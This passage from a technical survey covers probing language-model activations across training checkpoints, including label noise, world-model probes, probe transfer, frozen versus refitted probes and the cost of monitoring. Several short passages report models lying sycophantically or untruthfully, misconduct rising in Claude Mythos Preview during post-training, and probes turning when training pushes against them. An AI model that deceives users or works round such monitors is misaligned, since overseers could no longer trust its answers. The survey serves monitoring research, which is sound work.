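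Developers of frontier models mostly care about the real world, which no program can fully simulate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a network able to track an Othello board may still be unable to track the wider world, which is open-ended, noisy and partly random. These properties also make the real world hard to label.

### What wrong labels do to a probe score

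Suppose a probe that answers yes or no is right in a fraction A of cases, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. The probe agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

With e = 0.1, a true rise in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.95 appears as a rise from 0.78 to 0.86. Every true change is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 in this case. Even a perfect probe scores only 0.90. The smaller rise is harder to distinguish from chance. If a developer tests the two checkpoints on separate random samples, they need about 2.6 times as many examples to detect the rise as reliably as with perfect labels.

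If e is known and constant, the developer can correct for random errors by solving the formula for A. But if someone cleans up the labels partway through a training run and e falls from 0.10 to 0.05, a probe whose true accuracy stays at 0.85 appears to improve from 0.78 to 0.815. The developer therefore has to rescore earlier checkpoints after any change to the labels.

The formula assumes that the probe and the labels make their mistakes independently. If c is the fraction of cases in which both are wrong, the general version is

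observed accuracy = A − e + 2c

The table keeps e at 0.1 and varies only the overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Observed when A = 0.85 | Observed when A = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same cases | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Independently | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| As often as possible | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, the probe improves by ten points but its score stays the same. If it then became perfect, its score would fall to 0.90.

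Systematic errors also affect what the probe learns. If annotators share a misconception, a direction in the activations that matches their beliefs fits the labels better than one that matches the truth, so the fitting procedure will favor it. A language model may well contain such a direction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that models trained on human text learn the simplified picture of the world that people use, rather than the world itself.

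To separate the two, researchers need examples on which they disagree, such as common misconceptions with known corrections. Truthfulness probes, which predict whether a statement is true or an answer is honest, have the same problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that when a model answers truthfully, its output matches the correct answer, so a probe fitted to those cases could be reading either one. The paper cites earlier work in which models answered untruthfully and probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

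### Places and dates from databases

Outside games and simulations, the easiest facts to label are those already recorded. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the coordinates of 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and built similar datasets for the United States and New York City. They also collected the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines. They ran each name through Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to predict the coordinates or date. The table gives each probe's r², where 1 is perfect prediction.

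| Labels | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Death years | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A database provides thousands of labels with little work, but only for things its contributors thought worth recording. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, so their worldwide labels cover the places that models have probably read most about. English Wikipedia also covers English-speaking countries more thoroughly. The United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country, so a probe could learn that stations tend to be British. Databases also go out of date, which matters much more for the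 name of a company's chief executive than for the location of a lake.

Even when every label is right, it may be unclear what information the probe is getting from the network. A network might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's position from the labels and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, their error measure is the proportion of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places from the country being tested. The probes put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates, which the paper calls weak evidence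 that the model itself represents location.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that each summarise which other words a given word tends to occur with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name, without any network processing the name, was enough to predict coordinates with an r² of 0.50 to 0.59. A variant with one vector for each Wikipedia article reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Predicting from the correct country alone would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the data used to fit the probes, every set of vectors or activations did worse on those continents than guessing their average position.

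Li and colleagues left open whether the place and date representations count as "learned" or were already in the data. Barenholtz's findings make it likely that much, though perhaps not all, of the score comes from word associations. After he removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that country membership could linearly predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude.

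During a training run, r² could therefore climb from 0.5 to 0.9 mainly because the network was getting better at sorting names into countries. A developer can check this without new labels by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the labels, then computing r² on the remainders.

### Spatial relations in text

A program that writes the text can also produce the labels. For *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) generated sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 objects and six relations, and recorded each object's position. Linear probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model recovered the relations almost perfectly.

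However, the label is already in the sentence, so a program that searched for the word "above" would score just as well. The high score is therefore little evidence of an internal model of space.

The causal test from the same study is more informative. The team added a direction for one relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials. Success varied widely by relation, even though probe accuracy was near-perfect for all six. The answer matched in all 300 trials for "above", "below" and "left", compared with 79 of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain why the single word "behind" had the lowest success rate.

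A better test would label relations that the text implies but never states. If the text says that the cup is left of the book and the book is left of the lamp, the program can calculate from the objects' coordinates that the cup is left of the lamp. Searching for a word would not answer questions about objects several steps apart in a long, mixed list of relations. The labels would still be exact, but the scenes would have to be simple enough to generate, and the sentences describing them would be much more uniform than ordinary writing.

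### Objects that move during a story

In a story, the correct label changes as the text goes on. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early attempt to probe for such changing states, with targets such as the contents of a beaker after a series of instructions. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), later work found that most of the 2021 paper's reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

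Drożdż and Heilbron used templates to generate more natural stories, and limited the events to picking up, putting down and moving objects. These events leave no doubt about where an object is, whereas it is less clear whether an egg still exists after being baked into a cake. The study tested behaviour rather than fitting probes, but its results show how well people might do as annotators. Participants had 40 seconds to read each story. When they had to write the final location themselves, they were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they saw. Two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to perfect throughout.

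Labels from hurried readers would be less accurate than the tested models' answers, and they would be worst on the hardest stories, where a strong model's improvement is most likely to show. Annotators with more time would do better.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, describes up to 12 changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1, and ends with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. A program keeps track of the contents, so every label is correct. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on computer code, and the team repeated the main probing tests on Llama-3.1-70B.

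The team considered two ways a model might do this task. It might update a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or wait until it reads which box the question is about and then collect the relevant information. To look for a full record, they fitted 100 "global" probes, one for each possible object, which predicted which of the seven boxes held the object or that it was "not present". They also fitted 100 "local" probes, which predicted only whether each object was in the box the question was about. Both sets used the activations at the last word of the prompt. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while the local probes reached almost 90% (chance is about 50%).

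The record might also have been elsewhere in the text, so Tang and colleagues fitted probes at the box number in each described change to predict what that box contained at that point. The table compares these with the local probes at the end of the question. Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probe detected, and precision is the share of its "present" predictions that were correct.

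| Model and position of the probe | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, at each change | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, at each change | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, end of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy alone would make the first and last rows look equally good, because most objects are not in the box in question. If the three figures in the first row all covered the same cases, 1,000 cases would include about 45 in which the object was present. The probe would find 13 of these, miss 32, and wrongly report the object as present in 87 others. It would correctly report the object as absent in the remaining 868, which account for nearly all of its 88% accuracy. A probe that always answered "absent" would score about 95%.

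The average of the accuracy on present objects (29%) and the accuracy on absent ones (about 91%) is 60%, much closer to the 50% that guessing would give. For rare targets, this average, or recall and precision together, is better to plot during training than plain accuracy.

Rare targets also need much more accurate labels. Tang and colleagues' labels were exact, but if 1% of those 1,000 labels were wrong at random, about ten absent objects would be labeled "present", and even a perfect probe would appear to have only 82% recall. With 10% of the labels wrong, its apparent recall would be 30%, almost the same as the real result in the first row of the table.

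Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information at the end rather than building up a record of the boxes as they process the text. Someone who fitted only the global probes might have concluded that the models weren't tracking the objects at all. A low score can therefore mean that researchers guessed wrongly about how the model stores information.

The evidence against a running record is not conclusive. With the plain prompts used for probing, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box only 13% of the time after a single change to that box, and a model better at the task might keep a fuller record. But Llama-3.1-70B did better and showed the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. Linear probes at a few positions would also miss a record that was nonlinear or spread across the text.

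The study also found a problem that exact labels had hidden. In the original data, no object appears in two boxes, so "removed from this box" and "removed from every box" always have the same label. The models relied mostly on "removed from every box", marking a removed object in a way that suppresses it everywhere. Tang and colleagues then wrote texts in which the two labels differ. When the text said to remove a hat from Box 0 but the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

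### What a user believes or wants

Beliefs are harder to label because they can differ from the facts. A simulator can still label the beliefs of fictional characters. The story generator in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) records where every object is after each action, where each character thinks it is, and what each character thinks the others believe. If a character leaves the room before someone moves the keys, the program keeps the old location as that character's belief.

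*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories about false beliefs to probe two models of about 7 billion parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, including on tasks the probes were not fitted to. However, rewording the prompt in ways that should not matter changed how the models represented a character's belief, while their representation of the true situation was fairly stable. A probe curve for beliefs could therefore depend on the developer's choice of template.

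Data from real users doesn't include a record of their beliefs. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, avoided this problem by writing messages with a chosen intention. The messages came in pairs that ended with the same words about something the sender had made, and only the preceding clause showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. On phrasings new to it, a probe of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the intention correctly every time at the best layer. A classifier given only which words occurred scored 48%, about chance.

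In a harder version, the sender only implied the intention, for instance by mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio. Probes of six models with up to 14 billion parameters were right in 87 to 95% of cases, but the word-based classifier's accuracy rose to 65%. These labels record what Kwon meant the messages to convey, and no real sender confirmed them.

Human annotators could label real messages instead, and the usual check is whether they agree with one another. Kwon had three people judge whether 60 model replies offered feedback that the user had not asked for. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were judging visible text, so agreement about a hidden intention would probably be lower. Even high agreement would not prove the labels correct, because annotators can all misread the same joke.

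Language models can write examples for a chosen label, but their word choice gives clues to that label. In a study that Barenholtz re-examined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about characters who felt an assigned emotion, which served as the label. The instructions banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms. In a replication with a smaller model as the writer, 493 of the 1,300 texts had to be discarded, almost all because they named an emotion. Even in the remaining stories, the vocabulary associated with each emotion was enough for static word vectors to separate it from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

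In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what a model believes about its user, whether or not the belief is true, so they asked the model. For each conversation, they asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, such as the user's education or trust in AI. They averaged the answer probabilities over different orderings of the options and used the averages as labels.

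Using the model's own answers as labels makes sense for studying its beliefs, but it limits what the probe can add as an early warning. A developer can trust the labels only if they trust the model's answers, and in that case they can ask the model the questions directly. Early pretraining checkpoints are also poor at multiple-choice questions, so the labels would change during training.

### Questions nobody can answer yet

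The most worrying capabilities may involve questions that no database covers and no annotator can answer. In mathematics, and for some properties of software, labels can come from a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. These labels are about as reliable as labels can be, but they apply only to the formal statement, which may not capture what the researcher meant to ask. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that a statement is false, because that label requires a proof of its negation. If researchers leave out undecided statements, the test set will consist of the questions that are easiest for existing methods.

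For questions about future events, such as next year's elections or experiments, a developer could save a checkpoint's activations and label them once the results are known. The labels would come too late to stop the training run that produced the checkpoint, but they could show whether a similar probe deserves attention in the next run. Later checkpoints may have been trained on text that reports the outcomes, so a fair comparison can include only events that happened after the last of that training data was collected.

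Chance also limits how accurate a probe can be. If every event in a test had a 70% probability of happening, a probe that read those probabilities perfectly would be right only about 70% of the time. Developers rarely know this limit, so they usually can't tell whether a probe that has stopped improving has reached it.

Another language model will label anything at almost no cost, but two models trained on much of the same text are likely to share mistakes. Shared mistakes make c large in the formula above, so the score may stay high and flat while the tested model improves. If the labeling model is weaker, it is also most likely to be wrong about the questions that only the new model can answer.

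A small set of questions with known answers can reveal the overlap. There the developer can measure the probe's true accuracy, the labelling model's error rate and how often the two agree, and then calculate

c = (observed accuracy − A + e) / 2

If A is 0.85, e is 0.10 and the two agree in 90% of cases, both are wrong in 7.5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 1.5%. This estimate holds only for questions like those in the set, and questions with known answers are probably easier than the ones that matter.

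### Using a probe where there are no labels

Researchers can also fit a probe in a domain with good labels and apply it in one without them. This works only if the network represents the variable the same way in both domains. Most of the recent tests of this idea concern truthfulness or beliefs about users, and few concern the state of the world.

The results vary widely, even within a single study. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B. Probes fitted to any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, or lying in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. A probe fitted to that last kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, so it tended to rank true and false the wrong way round. A single probe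 fitted to all the domains worked well on each of them, which suggests that varied training examples help, but this does not show how the probe would do on a domain left out of its training data.

Transfer can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted to simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. A developer who had labels only for the simple statements and chose the layer by its score on them would have had no reason to avoid layers 4 to 10.

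Two of the studies of users reached opposite results on whether probes fitted to explicit statements also work on other text. Holmov and colleagues fitted probes to prompts that stated the user's attributes, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. (The score combines precision and recall and gives every possible answer equal weight.) Probes fitted to natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on other natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the prompts with stated attributes. Kwon's probe, by contrast, was trained on messages that stated the user's intention, and it made no mistakes on hand-written messages that didn't.

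The difference probably has several causes. Kwon's probe distinguished only two intentions, and its training examples varied in phrasing but had identical endings, which made it hard for the probe to rely on particular words. In Holmov and colleagues' test, the meaning of the labels also changed, from what the prompt stated to what the model answered about the user, so part of the drop may reflect that change rather than a failure of the probe.

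There is some indirect evidence that a probe fitted on general examples can transfer to a specialised field. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used 292 general examples of truthful and invented answers to fit a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Applying the probe's scores to a related medical model raised that model's accuracy from 48.8% to 55.0%. The scores were therefore useful in medicine, but the higher accuracy doesn't show how often a probe would be right about the medical model's answers.

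A developer can estimate how well a probe will transfer to an unlabelled domain by fitting it without one of the labelled domains, then testing it on that domain's labels. This test is most informative if the training and test domains differ in the same way as the labelled and unlabelled ones, for example if the developer fits the probe on short programs and tests it on long ones. The choice of domains matters. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole types of place or work, the error of the largest model's probes rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for places worldwide, but from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books.

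A probe that transfers well at one checkpoint may not do so later in training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also compared models before and after the post-training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes transferred much better between sycophantic lying and the ordinary types of truth before post-training than after it. A developer who had tested transfer only on a pretraining checkpoint would have overestimated the probe's reliability after post-training.

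## Measuring many checkpoints as the network changes, and what it costs

Every training step changes a network a little, and post-training changes it abruptly. A probe that fits one checkpoint may therefore not fit the next, even with a well-chosen variable and correct labels. A developer who wants to plot probe results across checkpoints has to decide whether to keep the old probe or fit a new one each time. This choice affects what the curve means and the resources needed to produce it.

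### Frozen and refitted probes

Suppose a network represents a yes-or-no fact with two activations. At the first checkpoint, the first activation averages +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case. The second has the same standard deviation but is unrelated to the answer. A probe that predicts yes whenever the first activation is positive is right 97.7% of the time.

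If later training rotates this pattern by an angle θ towards the second activation, the averages on the first activation shrink to ±cos θ. At 60 degrees they are ±0.5, and the frozen probe is right 84.1% of the time. At 90 degrees its accuracy is 50%. A refitted probe would score 97.7% at every angle, because the network still holds all the information.

Training can also shift activations without rotating them. If the first activation rises by 1 in every case, the "no" cases average 0, so the frozen probe gets half of them wrong and its accuracy drops to 75%. Its AUROC doesn't change, because the "yes" cases still rank above the "no" cases just as often. AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether a direction still carries the information, but a developer who uses a fixed alarm threshold also has to check whether the scores have shifted.

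Refitting the probe solves both problems but creates others. The score can change because the network changed or because the fitting went differently, for instance with another random sample of examples. The score can also stay the same even though the probe has started using different information. For example, an early network might represent only how many lines of a program have run, which often correlates with the counter's value, while a later one might represent the value itself.

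Choosing the best layer afresh at each checkpoint biases the reported score upward, because the highest of 100 noisy scores usually overstates that layer's true performance. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, excluded one of their older plots because its layer was chosen using test accuracy. Fixing the layer in advance, or choosing it on separate examples, avoids this bias.

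A frozen probe is limited for early warning because nobody can fit it before the network represents the variable. A developer therefore has to start by refitting a probe at each checkpoint. Once a probe scores clearly above its baseline, the developer can freeze it and run it alongside the refitted ones, since the two curves together are more informative than either alone.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely explanation |
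|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The information has stayed where it was |
| Falls | Steady | The information has moved |
| Falls | Falls | Less of the information is linearly readable |
| Steady | Rises | The network has added information in a new direction |

A third option is a crosscoder, which avoids the choice by fitting one set of features to all the checkpoints together.

### How long a frozen probe lasts

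A frozen probe can keep working for anywhere from about a thousand further training steps to more than a million, depending on what it reads. The shortest figure comes from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a study of small models in which frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. According to Dingeto, a 2026 paper by Duan found the same kind of drift in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

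Dingeto also found a repair that needs no labels. Run the same inputs x through both checkpoints, giving old activations z₀(x) and new ones z_t(x), and find the matrix A and constant b that minimise

Σ ‖A z_t(x) + b − z₀(x)‖²

The old probe then reads A z_t(x) + b instead of z_t(x). This restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases tested, so the information was still in the activations but encoded differently. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. The repair is easy because unlabelled text is plentiful, but it can recover only what the old activations contained. It would help a developer follow a variable the network has already learned, but not detect a new one.

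Ravulapalli and Chadha measured a slower decline during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. Each of their prompts pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting words, and then asks for the task paired with one of the names. For a probe frozen before reinforcement learning, accuracy at finding the right task fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With refitted probes, it fell about half as much, to 0.792. They warn that the gap between frozen and refitted accuracy doesn't cleanly separate information that moved from information that was lost. In another measurement on the same training run, with ten pairs in each prompt, a refitted probe showed no clear trend, which makes the decline in the refitted probes less certain.

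How much post-training affects a probe can also depend on the probe's position. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text. Probes fitted before post-training still worked afterwards at positions within the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even probes fitted and tested on the same version of the model did worse at the answer position after post-training, on at least one set of texts. Developers who probe only the final token, which takes the fewest resources, are probing where post-training has the most effect.

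In these examples, training did not reward or punish the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a model is trained against a probe, refitted probes can turn by up to about 90 degrees to follow the representation. The section "What happens to a probe score when training pushes on it" covers this case.

A frozen probe can also stay accurate while the network changes how it uses the information the probe reads. Anthropic looked for this kind of change in Claude Mythos Preview while trying to explain why some kinds of misconduct became more common during post-training. The causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training, so a change in a feature's activity could not by itself explain a change in behaviour. The team also found no clear relationship between a feature's causal effect and how much its activity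 had shifted. Anthropic doesn't say how many features changed, but this is evidence from a frontier model that the results of a causal test can also become outdated as training continues.

### Predicting success on OLMo-3 and Apertus

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, followed frozen probes over a much longer stretch of training. Their probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which is a fact about the model rather than the world. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and used six sets of questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. They sampled eight answers to each question from the base model and used the share of correct answers as the label.

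The study compared three kinds of probe. The "submodel" probe is a small transformer that takes in the model's activations layer by layer. The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probe adds small trainable matrices to the model's own weights. The linear probe fits one regression per layer and averages their predictions. When the probes were both fitted and tested at step 800,000, the average AUROC was 0.79 for the submodel probe, 0.68 for the LoRA probe and 0.58 for the linear probe. Predicting success from the model's loss on the question also gave 0.58.

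The table compares probes frozen at step 200,000 with probes refitted at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint tested | Submodel, frozen | Submodel, refitted | LoRA, frozen | LoRA, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Step 600,000 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Step 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Step 1,400,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Final | 0.75 | not tested | 0.57 | not tested |

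The submodel probe lost almost no performance over more than a million training steps, while the LoRA probe's performance fell towards chance. Liu and colleagues explain that a LoRA probe consists of corrections to particular weights, which become obsolete as those weights change. On the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, a submodel probe from step 100,000 still had an AUROC of 0.75 at step 656,000.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and success stays the same throughout training. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned which questions are hard. Most questions that are hard at step 200,000 are probably still hard at the end, so a probe that measured only difficulty would also transfer well. The submodel probe is powerful enough to learn difficulty because it is itself a small language model. The two baselines, the linear probe and the loss, don't rule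 this out. A probe given only the text of the question, without the model's activations, would be a better control.

The team's test supports this explanation. They added random noise at two strengths to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint, then compared the model's true average score with the predicted one.

| Weights | True score | Predicted score | AUROC of the probe from step 800,000 |
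|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.79 |
| Weaker noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.78 |
| Stronger noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.76 |

The stronger noise lowered the model's score by 0.205 points, but the predicted score fell by only 0.060. AUROC hardly changed, because it measures how well the probe ranks questions within one checkpoint and is unaffected if all the predictions are too high. Liu and colleagues see the test as evidence that the probe can warn of serious damage. The prediction did move in the right direction, but anyone who relied on its value would have badly underestimated the damage.

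Apertus, another open model, shows a milder version of the same weakness in ordinary training. A probe frozen at step 400,000 of the 8-billion-parameter version had lost little AUROC by step 2,627,000 (0.78 to 0.74), but its mean squared error had risen from 0.080 to 0.138. A probe refitted at the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from using an outdated probe. The rest would have occurred even with refitting, perhaps because success had become harder to predict. A capability indicator has to be comparable across checkpoints, so error in the level of the score matters more here than AUROC.

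### What probes save compared with generating answers

A probe needs only one pass through the model to process a question, whereas a normal test has to generate the answer token by token. Liu and colleagues write the total time as

T = T_init + N × t_eval

where T_init is the start-up time, N the number of evaluations and t_eval the time for each. Generating answers has no start-up time. For the base model, one round of generated answers took 0.78 hours and one round of probing took 0.05 hours, a speedup of 15.6 times. The savings were larger for the versions that write longer answers.

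| OLMo-3 version | Generating labelled answers | Training the probe | Speedup per evaluation | Evaluations to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 15.6 times | about 12 |
| Instruct | 35.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 61.4 times | 11 |
| Think (reasoning) | 112 hours | 2.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 |

The first two columns make up the start-up time, most of which is spent generating and marking answers to the training questions. Including this time, fifty evaluations of the base model take 8.4 + 50 × 0.05 = 10.9 hours with a probe and 39 hours without one. The probe is therefore 3.6 times faster overall, compared with 15.6 times faster when start-up time is excluded.

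The benefit also depends on keeping the probe frozen. Refitting it at every checkpoint means repeating the initial set-up, which takes 8.45 hours per checkpoint for the base model, nearly 11 times as long as generating the test answers directly. The team would have to produce new labels each time, because whether a model can answer a question changes from one checkpoint to the next. A world-model probe can reuse its labels, because the colour of E6 after twenty moves is the same whichever checkpoint processes the game. Refitting it requires only new activations and a new fit.

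A developer could also save time by testing the model on fewer questions. Over 50 evaluations, generating answers to a random 2% of the questions takes about as long as the probe does. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probe's estimate of the full score was off by 0.016 and the small sample's by 0.032. A 2% sample of MMLU's 14,000 test questions contains 280 questions and has a standard error of about 0.03, so sampling error alone could explain the small sample's miss.

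The probe was more accurate on this healthy checkpoint, but the sample's error is predictable and doesn't depend on the state of the model. On the network with stronger noise, the probe's estimate was 0.16 too high, while a random 2% of all six test sets, about 350 questions, would have come within 0.05 of the true score about 95% of the time. The small behavioural sample looks like the safer choice for spotting a sudden change in task success.

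### Costs for a model with a trillion parameters

No published study probes a public series of checkpoints at frontier scale, but simple arithmetic gives the rough size of most costs. Take a hypothetical dense model with a trillion parameters, where "dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. A test set of 10,000 prompts, each 1,000 tokens long, contains ten million tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so one checkpoint requires

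2 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a model with one trillion parameters, a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore cover 50 trillion tokens. Probing one checkpoint would take about one fifteen-millionth of the computation used for training, so probing 1,000 checkpoints would add about 0.007%.

Moving the weights may take longer than the computation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights occupy 2 terabytes, and loading them at one gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes. Thirty-two processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the computation in 26 minutes. Ravulapalli and Chadha, who ran much smaller models on a single machine with eight H100 processors, also spent more time downloading weights than computing.

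Storage depends on what the developer keeps. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each with 16,384 activations per token, at two bytes per activation. Saving everything takes

100 × 16,384 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ bytes

or 33 terabytes per checkpoint, which adds up to 3.3 petabytes for 100 checkpoints. Saving only the last token of each prompt takes 33 gigabytes. These dimensions are illustrative. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which gives only 0.32 trillion here. A trillion-parameter model with 100 layers would be about 29,000 activations wide and would need 58 terabytes, or 58 gigabytes for the last tokens.

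In either case, the full set of activations takes far more space than the 2 terabytes of weights. The sensible policy is to keep the weights, save activations at only a few positions, and recompute the rest if needed. A developer might also save activations from fewer layers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a probe using the first 16 of 32 layers had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.79 for all 32, but a probe using only the first eight had 0.70.

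Refitting linear probes also takes little computation. Probing 20 variables at 100 layers, with a control for every probe and five repeats, requires 20,000 fits per checkpoint. At three seconds per fit, 100 checkpoints would take 32 processors about two days. Getting enough examples is harder. With 16,384 activations and only 10,000 examples, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. The developer then has to penalise large weights, restrict the probe to fewer activations or pay for more labels.

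Labels are free if a program can compute them, but paying experts to write them is expensive. If two experts each spend five minutes on every example, labeling 10,000 examples for one variable takes 1,667 hours. At that rate, twenty variables would take one person more than 18 years of full-time work. The developer only has to collect the labels once, but has to do it before knowing which variables will be useful.

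Causal tests are where computation starts to matter, because every edit to the activations requires another pass through at least the later layers. Suppose a test uses 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens and tries ten layers, five strengths of edit and 21 directions, one from the probe and 20 random ones for comparison. That makes 1,050 passes over a million tokens, or

1,050 × 2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations

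for one variable at one checkpoint. Twenty variables at 100 checkpoints would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.4% of the training run. Skipping the layers before each edit would reduce this. A developer could also test only the checkpoints where a probe score has changed, but then a feature whose effect changed without any change in its score, as in Mythos Preview, would go unnoticed.

The engineering overhead is harder to estimate. A trillion-parameter model is spread over many processors, so the software has to collect activations from all of them. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) note in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that researchers keep rewriting the same interpretability tools for each new architecture. Their library slows each step by about 12% even when nobody is using it to read activations, which they consider low enough for constant monitoring during training. They demonstrated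 it on I-JEPA, a vision model, and frontier software may do better, but a 12% slowdown would add 12 days to a 100-day run. Probing saved checkpoints on separate machines avoids this delay.

Measuring many checkpoints of open models can take little computing time. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran probes and causal tests on six sizes of Pythia, eight checkpoints and four kinds of task, 192 combinations in all. The study took about 240 hours on a machine with two A100 GPUs, or 2.5 GPU-hours per combination. The largest of these models has 12 billion parameters, and the figure excludes the work of designing the study and checking its results.

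For a frontier developer, people's time is probably the tighter limit. Anthropic largely automated its monitoring of Mythos Preview, but staff still had to review the most worrying transcripts by hand. Someone also has to investigate each unexpected curve, and that person needs access to unreleased weights. Copying the weights elsewhere creates another copy to protect, while probing them inside the training cluster uses machines that could be training the model. Outside evaluators need the developer's help to do either. More efficient probes would do little to solve these problems.

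### Checkpoints with the wrong weights

All of these measurements assume that each checkpoint file contains the weights from the training step on its label. This was false for some checkpoints in Pythia, one of the most widely used public sets. Before collecting any results, Xun computed a content hash of the weights in each Pythia checkpoint. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it is always the same for identical contents and almost never the same for different ones. Xun required every checkpoint in a training run to have a different hash. Pythia-2.8B failed this check because files with different step labels held identical weights.

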